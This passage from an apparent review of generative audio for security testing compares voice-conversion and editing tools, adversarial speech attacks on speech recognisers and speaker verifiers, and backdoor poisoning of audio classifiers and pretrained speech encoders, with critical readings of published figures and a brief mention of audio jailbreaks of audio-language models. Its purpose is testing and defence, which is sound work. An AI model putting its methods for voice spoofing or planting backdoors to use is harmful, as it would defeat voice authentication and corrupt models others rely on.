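Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words. The converter in *DiffAttack* first replaces each speech sound with its average over many speakers, producing a mel-spectrogram that doesn't sound like any particular person. This spectrogram stays aligned with the source, so the converted speech keeps the original timing. Reverse diffusion, conditioned on the target's speaker embedding, then adds the new voice, and a vocoder produces the waveform. Other designs work on codes instead, and *X-VC* (2026) converts them as a stream so that it can be used while someone is speaking.

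*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) compares voice converters by how many transcription errors they add and how much they change the voice. Both measures are necessary because a converter that returned its input unchanged would add no errors. One system was the most intelligible when it used a voice from its training set, but the least intelligible when it cloned a voice from a reference clip, because its output was then far too long. The extra length improved its voice score, since speaker models are more reliable on long clips.

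Converted speech also retains traces of the source speaker's voice. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) tries to identify that speaker by comparing converted audio with recordings of known people. The top guess was right 79.8% of the time with one recording per person and 95.9% with twenty. A backdoor that uses a converted voice as its trigger may therefore respond to the target voice, to the remaining traces of the source speaker, or to the converter's effects on the audio. Converting the same clips to other voices, and other speakers to the target voice, would help show which of these triggers it.

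### Editing music and environmental sound

Text-guided editors change a recording to match a description, for example by replacing a guitar with a piano, or by adding or removing events such as a dog barking. *RFM-Editing 2* (2026) distinguishes editors that train on examples of edits from training-free ones, which reuse an existing generator and usually rely on inversion. *FlowSonic*, a training-free editor, stores the model's attention patterns while inverting a piece of music. These patterns link parts of the sound to words in the description, and *FlowSonic* reuses them during regeneration to preserve the musical structure.

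As with speech, there is a trade-off between changing a clip and preserving it. When Ge and colleagues tested music editing with AudioLDM2, partial noising matched the new description best, scoring 40.3, but scored only 0.411 for preservation. Their own method scored 37.4 for matching the description and 0.788 for preservation. These scores don't measure whether the words have changed. If somebody is talking in the clip, the editor regenerates the speech along with everything else, so a tester who wants to change only the background should also compare transcripts and voices from before and after the edit.

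### What to check after each operation

| Operation | Words | Voice | Prosody | Background | Splice points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from text | New; look for skipped or extra words | Imitates the reference | New, but may copy its pace and pitch | May copy the reference's recording conditions | None |
| Partial noising and regeneration | At risk as noise increases | Drifts as noise increases | Only the outline survives heavy noise | Changes throughout | None |
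| Inversion and regeneration | Stay where the text stays the same | Mostly stays | Small errors build up | Mostly stays | Only where the tool joins old and new parts |
| Gap filling | Change in the gap | Must match across the gap | New in the gap; later words may shift in time | Must match at the edges | Both edges of the gap |
| Editing by regenerating the whole utterance | Requested change, plus stray errors | Close to the source | Pitch and timing may drift | Generated again | None in the waveform |
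| Voice conversion | Should stay; check length and transcript | Changes, with traces of the source | Timing mostly stays; pitch may change | May change or disappear | None |
| Text-guided editing of music or environmental sound | Any speech is at risk | Any voice is at risk | Rhythm and melody may drift | Changes on purpose | None if the tool regenerates the whole clip |

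## Testing a deployed system with generated adversarial speech

Researchers attacked speech systems with adversarial examples well before they had good speech generators. They made these examples by adding a disturbance to a real recording. This older method still gives the attacker the most control over the system's error, but researchers later turned to generators because of its weaknesses.

### Disturbances added to a recording

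In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added quiet but audible sound to recordings to make the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe them as sentences the researchers had chosen. With white-box access, they succeeded every time. The best earlier attack could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original.

Later attacks hid the disturbance under the speech. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 encoders use a model of this effect to decide which details to discard. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same kind of model to put the disturbance where the speech would mask it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) kept a 100% attack success rate for arbitrary full sentences,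 and listeners in a study did not notice the changes.

Both results hold for a file that goes straight into the speech recogniser. If the attacker has to play the file through a loudspeaker, the system receives something else. In the notation of *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a speaker verifier accepts a played-back recording if $f(x_e, o(x_v)) \ge \tau$, where $x_e$ is the enrolment recording, $x_v$ the new one, $\tau$ the threshold, and $o$ everything that the loudspeaker, the air and the microphone do to the sound. The attacker doesn't know $o$ in advance. The usual answer is to search for a disturbance that works on average over many simulated rooms:

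$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[L(f(o(x+\delta)),\, y')\big]$$

A simulation needs a room impulse response, which records the echoes that a room adds to a single click. *Imperio* (2019) used simulated responses to attack an older type of speech recogniser in real rooms. The attack worked at distances of several metres, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. It was more robust with simulated responses than with responses measured on site, so the attacker did not need to visit the room first.

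An attack that survives playback in a room is harder to keep inaudible, probably because the disturbance has to be stronger to get through the echoes. The 2019 attack that passed the listening study also had a version for playback, but it worked only in simulated rooms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) put the hearing model and the simulated rooms into a single search, where most earlier methods had added them in a later step. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) still describes attacks that survive playback as typically audible.

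Disturbances also depend on the model the attacker made them for. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on live speech. The system listens to the first second or more, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a disturbance with one hundredth of the speech's energy for the next three seconds. The attack raised the word error rate of the speech recogniser wav2vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63%.

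That headline figure applies only if the disturbance is ready instantly, but the system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. With a one-second delay, word error rate averaged 17.0% across the four listening times tested. A version without text input reached 14.2%, so the language model helped much less than the headline figure suggests.

The same disturbances raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a speech recogniser with a similar design, to as much as 19%. None of the variants moved Whisper-small's word error rate more than about 1.5 percentage points from its normal 4%. Whisper starts from a mel-spectrogram instead of the raw waveform, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to repair a damaged stretch. If attacks developed on wav2vec 2.0 fail against Whisper, the tester has learned little about Whisper's robustness, since an attack made for Whisper might still succeed.

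### Choosing where to search

An adversarial search changes a set of numbers until the system errs, and the tester has to choose which numbers to change. They can be the samples of the waveform, of which there are thousands per second. Changing these lets a white-box attacker make the system produce almost any output, but most of the possible changes sound like noise. A search over prosody changes only features that vary in ordinary speech. A search in a generator's latent space changes the decoder's input, in the hope that the output will sound like real audio.

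*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) describes a network trained to alter the latent representation inside a neural codec, just before the codec rounds it to codes. Given a recording and a target speaker, the network produces the altered latent in one pass. Against a white-box speaker verifier, its targeted attacks succeeded 99.80% of the time and took 3.5 milliseconds per clip.

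The speed is real, and it matters for attacks on live audio, although it leaves out the time spent training the network. The evidence for stealth is much weaker. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that small moves in the latent space avoid audible artefacts, but they report no listening test. Nor do they report how the systems perform on recordings that have merely passed through the codec, the control that the previous section recommended. (For the verifier, codec damage alone could hardly produce a match with a chosen speaker, so the control matters more for their untargeted results.)

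Their comparison with older methods also needs care. Projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack that improves a disturbance in repeated steps, reached only 12.43% on the same verifier, but it had just ten steps, each as large as the whole permitted change, which left little room for refinement. Moving the search into a latent space also doesn't by itself make an attack stronger. On one-second spoken commands, the latent attack reached 77.65%, while a network that writes its disturbance directly into the waveform reached 93.56%.

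### Changing only the prosody

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-tested attack that uses generated speech. Its speech generator takes the original recording, the recording's text and a list of numbers controlling the prosody. The attack searches only the prosody numbers, keeping the words and the overall character of the voice fixed. It first tries many variants and recombines the better ones, then makes finer adjustments. The score that guides the search combines closeness to the target phrase, in spelling and in sound, with a predicted quality rating.

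The attacker sees only the transcripts. Across five speech recognisers, including commercial services from Google, Microsoft and iFlytek, the attack had a mean success rate of 84.9% and used 1,157 queries on average. Success required the transcript to match the target phrase exactly, which is a strict test. But the target phrases were easier than arbitrary ones, because Yu and colleagues made them by replacing some or all of the words in the original sentence with others of the same part of speech. The attack also worked better when the original and the target shared more speech sounds, so the 84.9% rate does not apply to arbitrary pairs of recordings and target sentences.

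The attack also reached 99.2% on two speaker recognition systems. These were easier targets because both used methods that predate today's neural speaker embeddings, had only five enrolled speakers, and returned a confidence score with every reply.

Yu and colleagues asked 168 people to rate the quality of a small set of clips. The adversarial clips scored 3.58 out of 5, the originals 3.77, and clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method 1.89. The listeners also wrote down what they heard, and got 4.68% of the words wrong in the adversarial clips and 2.15% in the originals. Transcription is the more useful test, because if people hear the original words and the speech recogniser writes others, the recogniser has made an error. A quality rating can't establish that, as the last of the attacks below shows.

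### DiffAttack: a cloned voice that the identifier also accepts

SMACK makes a system name the wrong speaker, but the clip doesn't sound like that speaker to a person. DiffAttack, which Wang and colleagues published in January 2025, uses voice conversion to make chosen speech sound like the target to a person, and also tries to make a speaker identifier return the target's name.

A good clone isn't enough for that. The identifier recognised only 28.40% of plainly converted clips as the target. A converter learns to reproduce a voice well overall, but it may lose some of the features the identifier relies on.

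The previous section described the converter, which reduces speech to average sounds and then adds the target's voice by reverse diffusion. DiffAttack changes how the converter learns that last step. During training, a speaker classifier $f$ examines the mel-spectrogram at the current noise level, $x_t$. If the classifier already names the target speaker $y'$, training continues as usual. If it names somebody else, the method looks for a small change that would correct it:

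$$\min_\delta L(f(x_t + \delta),\, y') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| < \epsilon$$

The altered spectrogram $x_t + \delta$ then enters the training loss. The effect is easier to see in an earlier version of the attack, where the loss pulls the converter's output towards the altered spectrogram, so the converter gradually learns to make such changes itself.

DiffAttack needs the classifier only during training, whereas the guidance described earlier uses it while sampling every new clip. Once trained, the converter runs without the classifier, takes no more computation than usual, and adds no separate disturbance to the finished waveform. The attacker has less control over each clip, because the sampling process doesn't adjust if a clip is failing. The attacker can still run the converter again with fresh noise, so a tester should record how many tries each success took.

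Wang and colleagues converted 500 source utterances into the voices of ten target speakers, five women and five men. Listeners rated the quality of the clips and their similarity to the target, both from 1 to 5:

| Method | Attack success rate | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion conversion | 28.40% | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| Older converter with the adversarial constraint | 57.30% | 3.65 | 3.76 |
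| Diffusion converter trained directly with the speaker classifier | 57.60% | 3.72 | 3.74 |
| DiffAttack | 65.76% | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Plain conversion plus an optimised disturbance | 73.40% | 3.40 | 3.71 |

The margins of error on the ratings are between 0.04 and 0.07, so the ratings show no clear difference in quality between DiffAttack and plain conversion. When listeners compared clips side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, they rated DiffAttack 0.13 below plain conversion and the added disturbance 0.35 below. DiffAttack therefore succeeds nearly as often as the added disturbance while reducing quality much less.

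The 73.40% that Wang and colleagues call an upper limit is the result of only one method of adding a disturbance. Bhattacharya and colleagues reached 99.80% against a verifier of the same type, although on a different task and dataset.

A more serious problem is that the classifier used in training and the identifier under attack are both ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker model. DiffAttack is therefore a white-box attack, and its results do not show how well the clips would work on a system the attacker had never seen. The task was also speaker identification, and a verifier with a strict threshold might reject many of the clips the identifier attributed to the target.

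The best evidence on unfamiliar systems comes from an earlier attack in the same series. In *Pseudo-Siamese Network based Timbre-reserved Black-box Adversarial Attack in Speaker Identification*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained a substitute classifier, with a different architecture, to imitate the identifier's outputs. It matched the identifier on 91.44% of clips. Attacks made with the substitute succeeded 55.38% of the time, compared with 60.58% for attacks made with the identifier itself and 29.60% for plain conversion. The loss was modest, but conditions favoured the attacker because the identifier returned a probability for every speaker and the substitute was trained on the same speech collection as the identifier.

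It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from exploiting a weakness in the identifier, because a converter that imitated the target more closely would score higher too. *Timbre-reserved Adversarial Attack in Speaker Identification* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes a control for this. Training a converter to bring its output closer to real speech, with no adversarial aim, raised its attack success rate from 29.60% to 47.84%. The adversarial version of the same converter reached 60.58%, so closer imitation could explain up to 18 of the 31 percentage points gained.

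Both parts of the gain are bad for the owner of a speaker identification system, but they call for different responses. Retraining the identifier on adversarial clips may help if the gain comes from exploiting a weakness in it. If the clone is simply a better imitation of the speaker, the owner may need a separate deepfake detector.

Wang and colleagues did not test DiffAttack against any deepfake detector. Their 2023 study used four, but those detectors had equal error rates of 25.6% to 45.7%, where guessing gives 50%, and plain conversion already fooled them 84.58% of the time.

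### GATAS: speech sounds nudged towards noise

GATAS, published in July 2026 by Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, is a tool for testing speech recognisers. It uses a text-to-speech model to speak a sentence, rather than starting from a recording, and alters the model's internal representation of each phoneme (speech sound) before the model turns it into audio.

The model describes each phoneme with 512 numbers. Let $h$ be the description of the whole sentence and $h_{noise}$ random numbers with the same mean and spread. GATAS mixes the two:

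$$h' = (1-\kappa)\,h + \kappa\, h_{noise}$$

Each phoneme has one weight $\kappa$, between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (replaced by noise). For example, if one of a phoneme's 512 numbers is 0.6, the matching noise value is −0.4, and $\kappa$ is 0.2, the new number is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.40. For a sentence of 30 phonemes, the search chooses 30 weights instead of 15,360 separate numbers. GATAS doesn't change the parts of the model that produce the timing, rhythm and voice.

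The search has two objectives. It tries to change the transcript, and it tries to keep the audio close to the unaltered synthetic version. For the audio it uses PESQ, an automatic measure of how similar a clip sounds to a reference, whose reliability is a question for later. For the transcript it uses the overlap between the content words in the original sentence and those in the transcript:

$$F_1 = \frac{|W_{original} \cap W_{transcript}|}{|W_{original}|}$$

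Suppose the speech recogniser transcribes "turn on the light" as "turn on the night". After "on" and "the" are removed, the original has two content words, "turn" and "light". Only "turn" is in the transcript, so the overlap is 1/2 = 0.5. A lower overlap is better for the attacker, and 0.5 is just low enough to meet the target that Wilbrand Peña and colleagues set.

The two objectives can conflict, so the search drops a candidate only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. For example, it keeps both a clip with overlap 0.5 and an audio change of 0.15 and a clip with overlap 0.25 and a change of 0.30, because the first changes the audio less and the second has lower overlap. It drops a third clip with overlap 0.5 and a change of 0.25, because the first clip has the same overlap and changes the audio less. The search then varies the surviving weights and stops when a clip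 meets both targets or after 10,000 queries.

The overlap score can miss a lost word that changes the meaning. Standard lists of function words include "not", so if the transcript of "do not open the door" lost the "not", the overlap would still be 1 and the search would register no error. The score can also count a harmless spelling as a lost word. One of the published examples turns "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" into "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road". The overlap is again 0.5, but "Heiks" is only an odd spelling of what the voice said.

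### What the GATAS results mean

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested 100 sentences on Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, and compared GATAS with three other attacks. One used the same search but mixed the finished waveform with noise. Another was SMACK, adapted to accept any error in place of a chosen phrase. The last was white-box projected gradient descent. Ten listeners rated ten clips from each method for technical quality and for how coherent and meaningful the speech was:

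| Method | Changed transcripts | Technical quality | Coherence | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – |
| GATAS | 98% | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 |
| Waveform mixed with noise | 99% | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 |
| SMACK, adapted | 100% | 1.31 | 1.57 | 300 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 |

The comparison with the noisy waveform is well designed because both versions use the same objectives and the same kind of search, and only the search space differs. The waveform version caused errors by ruining the sound, while GATAS kept the sound almost intact. This is good evidence for searching in the generator's latent space when the tester has no access to the model's internals.

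The 98% is less impressive than it looks because it counts any change in the transcript as a success. The targets that guide the search are much stricter, so a clip could count without ever meeting them. On average, the GATAS transcripts changed by 0.047 per character, which would be about two characters in a 40-character sentence. The study also gives no error rate for Whisper tiny on the unaltered synthetic sentences, so some of the errors may have been present before the attack.

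GATAS changes the speech sounds themselves. If it moves the "l" in "light" far enough, the word may become "night", and the speech recogniser is then right to transcribe it that way. Coherence ratings don't show which word listeners heard, because someone who clearly heard "turn on the night" could still give a high mark. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by having people transcribe the clips. Anyone who uses GATAS to find faults should do the same, and keep only the clips in which listeners agree on the original words.

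SMACK scored 1.31 in this comparison, whereas Yu and colleagues' listeners gave the original attack 3.58. The adaptation tested here lacked the target phrase that the original search was built around, and it had 300 queries, where the original used 1,157 on average. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues attribute the weak result to the missing target. Yu and colleagues' larger listening study is therefore the better guide to how the published attack sounds.

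Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also conclude that the choice of search space matters more than access to the model. Their figures support this only for sound quality. The gradient attack needed 200 queries, compared with about 5,000 for GATAS, and changed the meaning of the transcripts about twice as much by an automatic measure (0.870 against 0.439). A commercial service might well notice, or charge for, 5,000 nearly identical requests.

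GATAS also can't aim for a particular wrong sentence. It starts from synthetic speech in a single voice, so the 4.92 in the table is a rating of a clean machine voice. To alter something a real person said, an attacker would first have to clone that person's voice. All tests sent digital files directly to one small speech recogniser.

### Loudspeakers and telephone lines

Of the four generator-based attacks here, only SMACK has results for real playback. Yu and colleagues played clips through a loudspeaker in an ordinary-sized room and recorded them on four phones. They compared SMACK with two attacks that add disturbances to the waveform, one made for speech recognisers and the other for speaker recognition:

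| Distance | SMACK | Disturbance, speech recogniser | Disturbance, speaker recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 56.8% | 23.6% | 33.7% |
| 100 cm | 44.0% | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| 150 cm | 38.1% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| 200 cm | 30.4% | 4.7% | 12.8% |

Prosody survives better, presumably because echoes blur the fine detail of a waveform but leave the pitch and length of words mostly recognisable. Background noise reduced SMACK's rate more than distance did, to 12.3% when the noise was about as loud as the clip. Simulating the room during the search raised the rate at 50 cm to 64.7%, but left it at 30.4% at two metres.

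Yu and colleagues provide a baseline for these percentages. At two metres, the systems correctly transcribed only 56.7% of ordinary recordings and identified the right speaker in 64.2%. Even an attack that playback degraded no more than ordinary speech could hardly have scored much above 60% at that distance. Much of the drop from the digital results is therefore due to the equipment and the room, and a better microphone would probably help the attacker as well as the user.

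It is reasonable to guess that DiffAttack and GATAS survive playback better than an added disturbance, since their effect is also part of the speech. However, the change from "hikes" to "Heiks" was concentrated in a narrow range of frequencies, and a room could easily smear a detail of that size. Bhattacharya and colleagues' attack might be even more fragile, because it depends on exactly how the codec's decoder renders the altered latent.

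There is no evidence on how these four attacks perform over telephone lines. This gap matters especially for DiffAttack, because callers often identify themselves by voice. A traditional phone line removes most of the sound above about 3.4 kHz and compresses the rest, which could strip out the features that DiffAttack learned to add. It could equally remove traces that a deepfake detector relies on. A tester can easily check by passing the attack clips through a telephone codec, along with real recordings of the target and clips converted without the attack. If the real recordings fail as often as the attack clips, the phone line is causing the failures.

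### Which attack to use for which test

| Attack | Access needed | Control over the error | Listener rating, with reference | Loudspeaker playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked waveform disturbance | White-box | Any full sentence | Changes went unnoticed | Simulated rooms only for the version above |
| SMACK | Transcripts, or decisions with confidence scores | A chosen phrase, more easily if it sounds similar; a chosen speaker | 3.58 (original 3.77) | 30–57%, depending on distance |
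| Codec latent attack | White-box | A chosen label or speaker | Not tested | Not tested |
| DiffAttack | White-box; a predecessor used output probabilities | A chosen speaker, in that speaker's voice | 3.88 (plain conversion 3.92) | Not tested |
| GATAS | Transcripts | None; any error counts | 4.81 (unaltered synthetic speech 4.92) | Not tested |

The ratings come from different listeners, who answered different questions about different recordings, so only the gap between an attack's rating and that of its own reference is very informative. DiffAttack and GATAS were both rated close to their generators' normal output. These gaps don't measure how the clips would compare with a real recording of a person.

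To find out how badly a speech recogniser could fail, a tester should use a white-box waveform attack. Few outsiders could carry one out, but a failure under this attack is the clearest sign of a weakness. To find errors that might also occur in ordinary use, a search over prosody or phonemes is more suitable, provided that people check the words in the generated audio. For speaker verification, DiffAttack is the most relevant approach, but the tester should train the converter against one speaker model and attack another, using the verifier's real threshold and keeping any deepfake detector switched on.

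Systems that pass speech to a language model need a further test. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* that the way a request is spoken can change whether the model refuses it.

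## Testing whether generated recordings can poison a training set

Unlike the attacks in the previous section, poisoning changes what the model learns, so testing it requires training models on poisoned data. Most published experiments use classifiers of spoken commands, speakers or emotions, which take little compute to train repeatedly.

### What the generator supplies, and what happens to the labels

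An attacker can use a generator to make the trigger itself, such as a snippet of synthetic speech to add to existing recordings. They can also generate whole recordings, as many as they can get into the dataset, or change the voice or emotion of an existing recording so that the new voice or emotion is the trigger.

If the model outputs audio, the attacker also needs a false output for it to learn, and a generator can make that too. *Ouroboros* (Zhou, Huang and Yan, 2026) describes an attack on speech enhancement models, which remove noise from recordings. The trigger was ordinary speech without noise, which needed no generator, but in one version the poisoned model replaced that speech with a synthetic voice saying "this is a test". One model did this in 84.15% of cases, and another, trained with a cruder synthetic voice, did so in 46.24%.

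In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives clips false labels, for example by adding the trigger to a recording of the word "right" and labelling it "left". The mislabelled clips have only the trigger in common, so the model learns to associate it with "left". In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct because the attacker adds the trigger only to recordings that really contain "left". The model can classify those clips from the word alone, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

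In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested poisoning with false labels and with correct labels on a set of ten spoken commands. With voice conversion as the trigger, false labels gave an attack success rate between 92.3% and 99.6% on four models at a poisoning rate of 1%. Correct labels gave an average of 73%, even with a poisoning rate of 9%.

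Cai and colleagues don't state whether that 9% is a share of the whole training set or of the "left" recordings alone. If the ten commands are about equally common, "left" recordings make up about 10% of the set. To alter 9% of the whole set using only those recordings, an attacker would have to alter about nine tenths of them. If the 9% refers to the "left" recordings alone, the attacker alters only about 0.9% of the set.

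### A different voice as the trigger

A converted voice alters each clip differently, so a defender can't find it by searching for a repeated sound. *Fake the Real* tested this kind of trigger with false labels at a poisoning rate of 1%. It used Speech Commands (recordings of single words), TIMIT (read sentences) and VoxCeleb1 (speech by public figures). The last column gives the result for BadNets, the older method with a fixed pattern:

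| Data and model | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, poisoned training | Attack success rate | Same, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, VGG19 | 98.01% | 97.59% | 99.04% | 99.98% |
| Speech Commands, WideResNet50 | 98.14% | 97.88% | 99.39% | 99.99% |
| TIMIT, SincNet | 99.77% | 99.29% | 100% | 100% |
| VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 92.72% | 92.11% | 99.94% | 99.84% |

The attack clearly works in this setting and barely reduces clean accuracy. It is less clear what the model learned. A further experiment on VoxCeleb1 planted three backdoors, each with its own target voice. The backdoors still activated in 92% to 99.75% of cases when the attacker converted new speech using a different sentence by the same target speaker. Speech converted to other voices activated them in at most 12.13% of cases, and the target speaker's own, unconverted speech never did.

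The backdoor therefore requires both the converter and the target speaker's voice. It probably responds to traces that the converter leaves when it imitates that speaker. An attacker can't activate it by hiring the target speaker to record clips, which a test using only converted clips would not have shown.

Ten people each compared ten clean clips with their converted versions. They all judged that the words were the same, and nobody found a clip abnormal. This is good evidence that the converter works, but the listeners didn't check whether each voice matched the name on its label.

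Training the poisoned models further on clean data halved the attack success rate for spoken commands but had little effect for speaker identification, even after 20 passes through the data.

### Emotion as the trigger

Emotion changes the pitch, loudness and pace of speech, and a voice converter can impose it on a neutral recording. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) tested emotion as a trigger for attacking speaker identification, using real recordings by actors rather than generated speech. They considered converting neutral clips but decided against it because nobody had validated the converted speech. They labelled the clips with the trigger emotion as the target speaker.

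The recordings came from the English and Mandarin halves of ESD, with ten speakers each, and from RAVDESS, with 24. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the attack success rate reached 98.9%, and clean accuracy never fell below 86.4%. Success rates varied widely, as Schoof and colleagues show in the preprint of the same paper. On English speech at the 10% poisoning rate, ECAPA-TDNN models predicted the target speaker in 82.0% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the emotion and the target's gender. For X-vectors, an older and smaller architecture, the range was 52.4% to 76.3%, and one of those results fell to 45.2% at the 5% poisoning rate. Success was also notably lower on RAVDESS, which supplied only 1,440 clips.

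This attacker controls more of the data than the poisoning rate suggests. Each half of ESD has 17,500 clips, or 3,500 per emotion. Schoof and colleagues removed the target speaker's own 350 clips with the trigger emotion, relabelled the other 3,150 and deleted enough of those to reach the chosen rate. A 10% rate requires deleting about half of them. No clip with the trigger emotion kept its correct label, so if the trigger is sadness, the attacker needs control over every sad recording in the dataset, which is 20% of the data.

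An everyday emotion is also an impractical trigger. Neutral speech was among the most effective triggers on ESD, but people speak neutrally most of the time, so the poisoned system would identify almost everyone as the target. The clean accuracy figures don't measure this problem if the clean test clips exclude the trigger emotion, as the relabelling implies.

Schoof and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes the neurons that respond least to clean recordings, in the hope that some of them serve only the backdoor. Pruning several layers reduced the attack success rate by up to 41.4% with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. That figure could mean percentage points or a proportion, but either way a backdoor with a 90% success rate before pruning would still work about half the time. Pruning worked best when it removed a small share of the neurons in many layers and the trigger was surprise.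 It was less effective when the trigger was neutral speech.

### Diffusion sampling

In *The last Dance*, Mengara (2024) presents BacKBayDiffMod as a backdoor attack built with diffusion models. He tested it on TIMIT and reports a 100% attack success rate on all six models, with clean accuracy between 89.81% and 97.31%.

The poisoning algorithm adds a clapping sound to a recording and changes its label to a false one. Mengara calls this a clean-label attack, although that term usually means the labels are correct. The diffusion step is a separate sampling routine that combines a data point with random noise and prediction probabilities. None of the published algorithms includes a network trained to remove noise from audio, which an ordinary diffusion model needs to generate speech.

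The results don't show that the diffusion step contributes anything. Mengara reports no run with only the clap and the false labels. These would probably be enough, since the fixed pattern in the table above reached at least 99.84% without any sampling. The paper also gives no poisoning rate and no accuracy for unpoisoned models. One of the six models is BERT, which processes text, and the paper doesn't explain how BERT classified recordings. A tester can examine the claim by training one model with the sampling step and one without it, using the same clap, labels and poisoning rate.

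### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that a neural network adds to a recording so that software can later identify its source. Designers want watermarks to be inaudible and to survive compression and noise, and attackers want the same from a trigger. In *Bloodroot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used AudioSeal, an existing watermark generator, to add a strengthened watermark to 1% of the training clips, and gave those clips false labels.

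The attack success rate was 95.1% to 96.9% on sets of ten and thirty spoken commands, and 89.6% to 99.0% on speaker identification. Clean accuracy was 92.8% to 95.2% on the commands and 84.0% to 91.3% on the speakers. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy for the same models trained without poisoned data, so we can't tell how much the poisoning lowered it.

They also fine-tuned the generator to make the watermark less noticeable, which raised the score on PESQ, the automatic quality measure that GATAS also used, from about 3.0 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues report that the fine-tuned version succeeds more often than the plain watermark at equal predicted quality. But at the settings in their main results, it succeeded less often in six of eight comparisons. They ran no listening test. They describe a version with correct labels but give no results for it.

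The watermark withstands filtering better than simpler triggers do. When Chen and colleagues removed most of the sound above 3.8 kHz, close to the limit of a traditional phone line, the success rate of an ultrasonic trigger fell from 97.26% to 1.28%. The plain watermark still worked in 44.58% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 53.49%. The attack is sensitive to the poisoning rate. With 0.5% of the clips poisoned instead of 1%, its success rate on ten commands was only about 50%.

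### Synthetic snippets in emotion datasets

In June 2026, Huang and colleagues published the most extensive test so far of synthetic speech as a trigger for emotion recognition. They used four collections of emotional speech, in Arabic, French, Mandarin and English, and trained four classifiers on each. Each classifier was built on an encoder pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech.

The trigger was a snippet of speech in a neutral synthetic voice, 10% as long as the average utterance. Each poisoned clip had the snippet added four fifths of the way through and was labelled "angry". If the average utterance lasted three seconds, the snippet would last 0.3 seconds and, in a clip of average length, begin at 2.4 seconds. The results at each poisoning rate, from 10% to 100%, were averaged over three training runs.

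The table gives their results at 60%. After each reported figure comes the rate corrected for clips that were angry to begin with, using the formula from the first section:

| Collection | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic, 3 emotions) | 100% → 100% | 97.3% → 96% | 98.7% → 98% | 88.0% → 82% |
| CaFE (French, 7) | 74.1% → 70% | 87.9% → 86% | 75.9% → 72% | 62.1% → 56% |
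| CASIA (Mandarin, 6) | 45.8% → 35% | 50.0% → 40% | 55.6% → 47% | 37.5% → 25% |
| JL Corpus (English, 10) | 88.2% → 87% | 77.8% → 75% | 82.6% → 81% | 66.0% → 62% |

The correction assumes equal numbers of clips per emotion. The Arabic collection contains natural rather than acted speech, so its classes may well be unequal in size. If more than a third of its test clips are angry, the true rates for that collection are lower than the table shows.

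Even after correction, most of these rates are far above what an ineffective trigger would produce. One of the French models, when trained on clean data, still classified triggered clips correctly 81.4% of the time, averaged over the emotions, so the snippet alone did little harm and the poisoning caused the errors.

The claim of success at "low poisoning ratios", questioned in the first section, has much less support. Even the lowest rate tested is ten times the rate in most of the studies above. The lowest rate for which the text gives a success figure is 40%, at which attack success on wav2vec 2.0 passed roughly 80% on the English collection. The attack needed a rate of about 50% on the model built on data2vec and a higher rate on WavLM. At 60%, in a collection with six balanced emotions, two thirds of all training labels are "angry" instead of one sixth, so a developer who counts the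 labels will notice.

The figures for clean accuracy and attack success also come from different sets of models. The reported average drop in clean accuracy, 2.36 percentage points, covers all poisoning rates up to 60%, while the success rates in the table are for 60% alone. The drop at 60% is probably larger than the average, because damage increases with the poisoning rate. The drop also differed between collections. It was only 0.05 points in Arabic but 4.60 in English, where the data2vec model fell from 77.1% to 67.6%.

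The trigger is a snippet of a second voice talking over the first. Huang and colleagues describe it as low in energy and imperceptible, but they report neither its loudness nor a listening test, and their formula for adding the snippet has no factor to make it quieter. Some listeners may miss it, but without a test, the claim that it is imperceptible is a guess.

The paper claims more about generators than its experiments support. It presents synthetic speech as a way to poison a dataset without any real recordings, but the generator made only the snippet. A recorded word, a tone or a click of the same length and loudness might have worked just as well, and Huang and colleagues tried none of them. They also trained each model on poisoned data separately, so their results show that several encoders are vulnerable but don't support the claim that backdoors transfer from one model to another.

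### Whether the attacker needs a generator

Cai and colleagues' 2023 study offers the most direct comparison, because it tested generated and simple triggers on the same ten commands, with false labels and a poisoning rate of 1%. Ten people also judged whether five clips from each main attack sounded natural:

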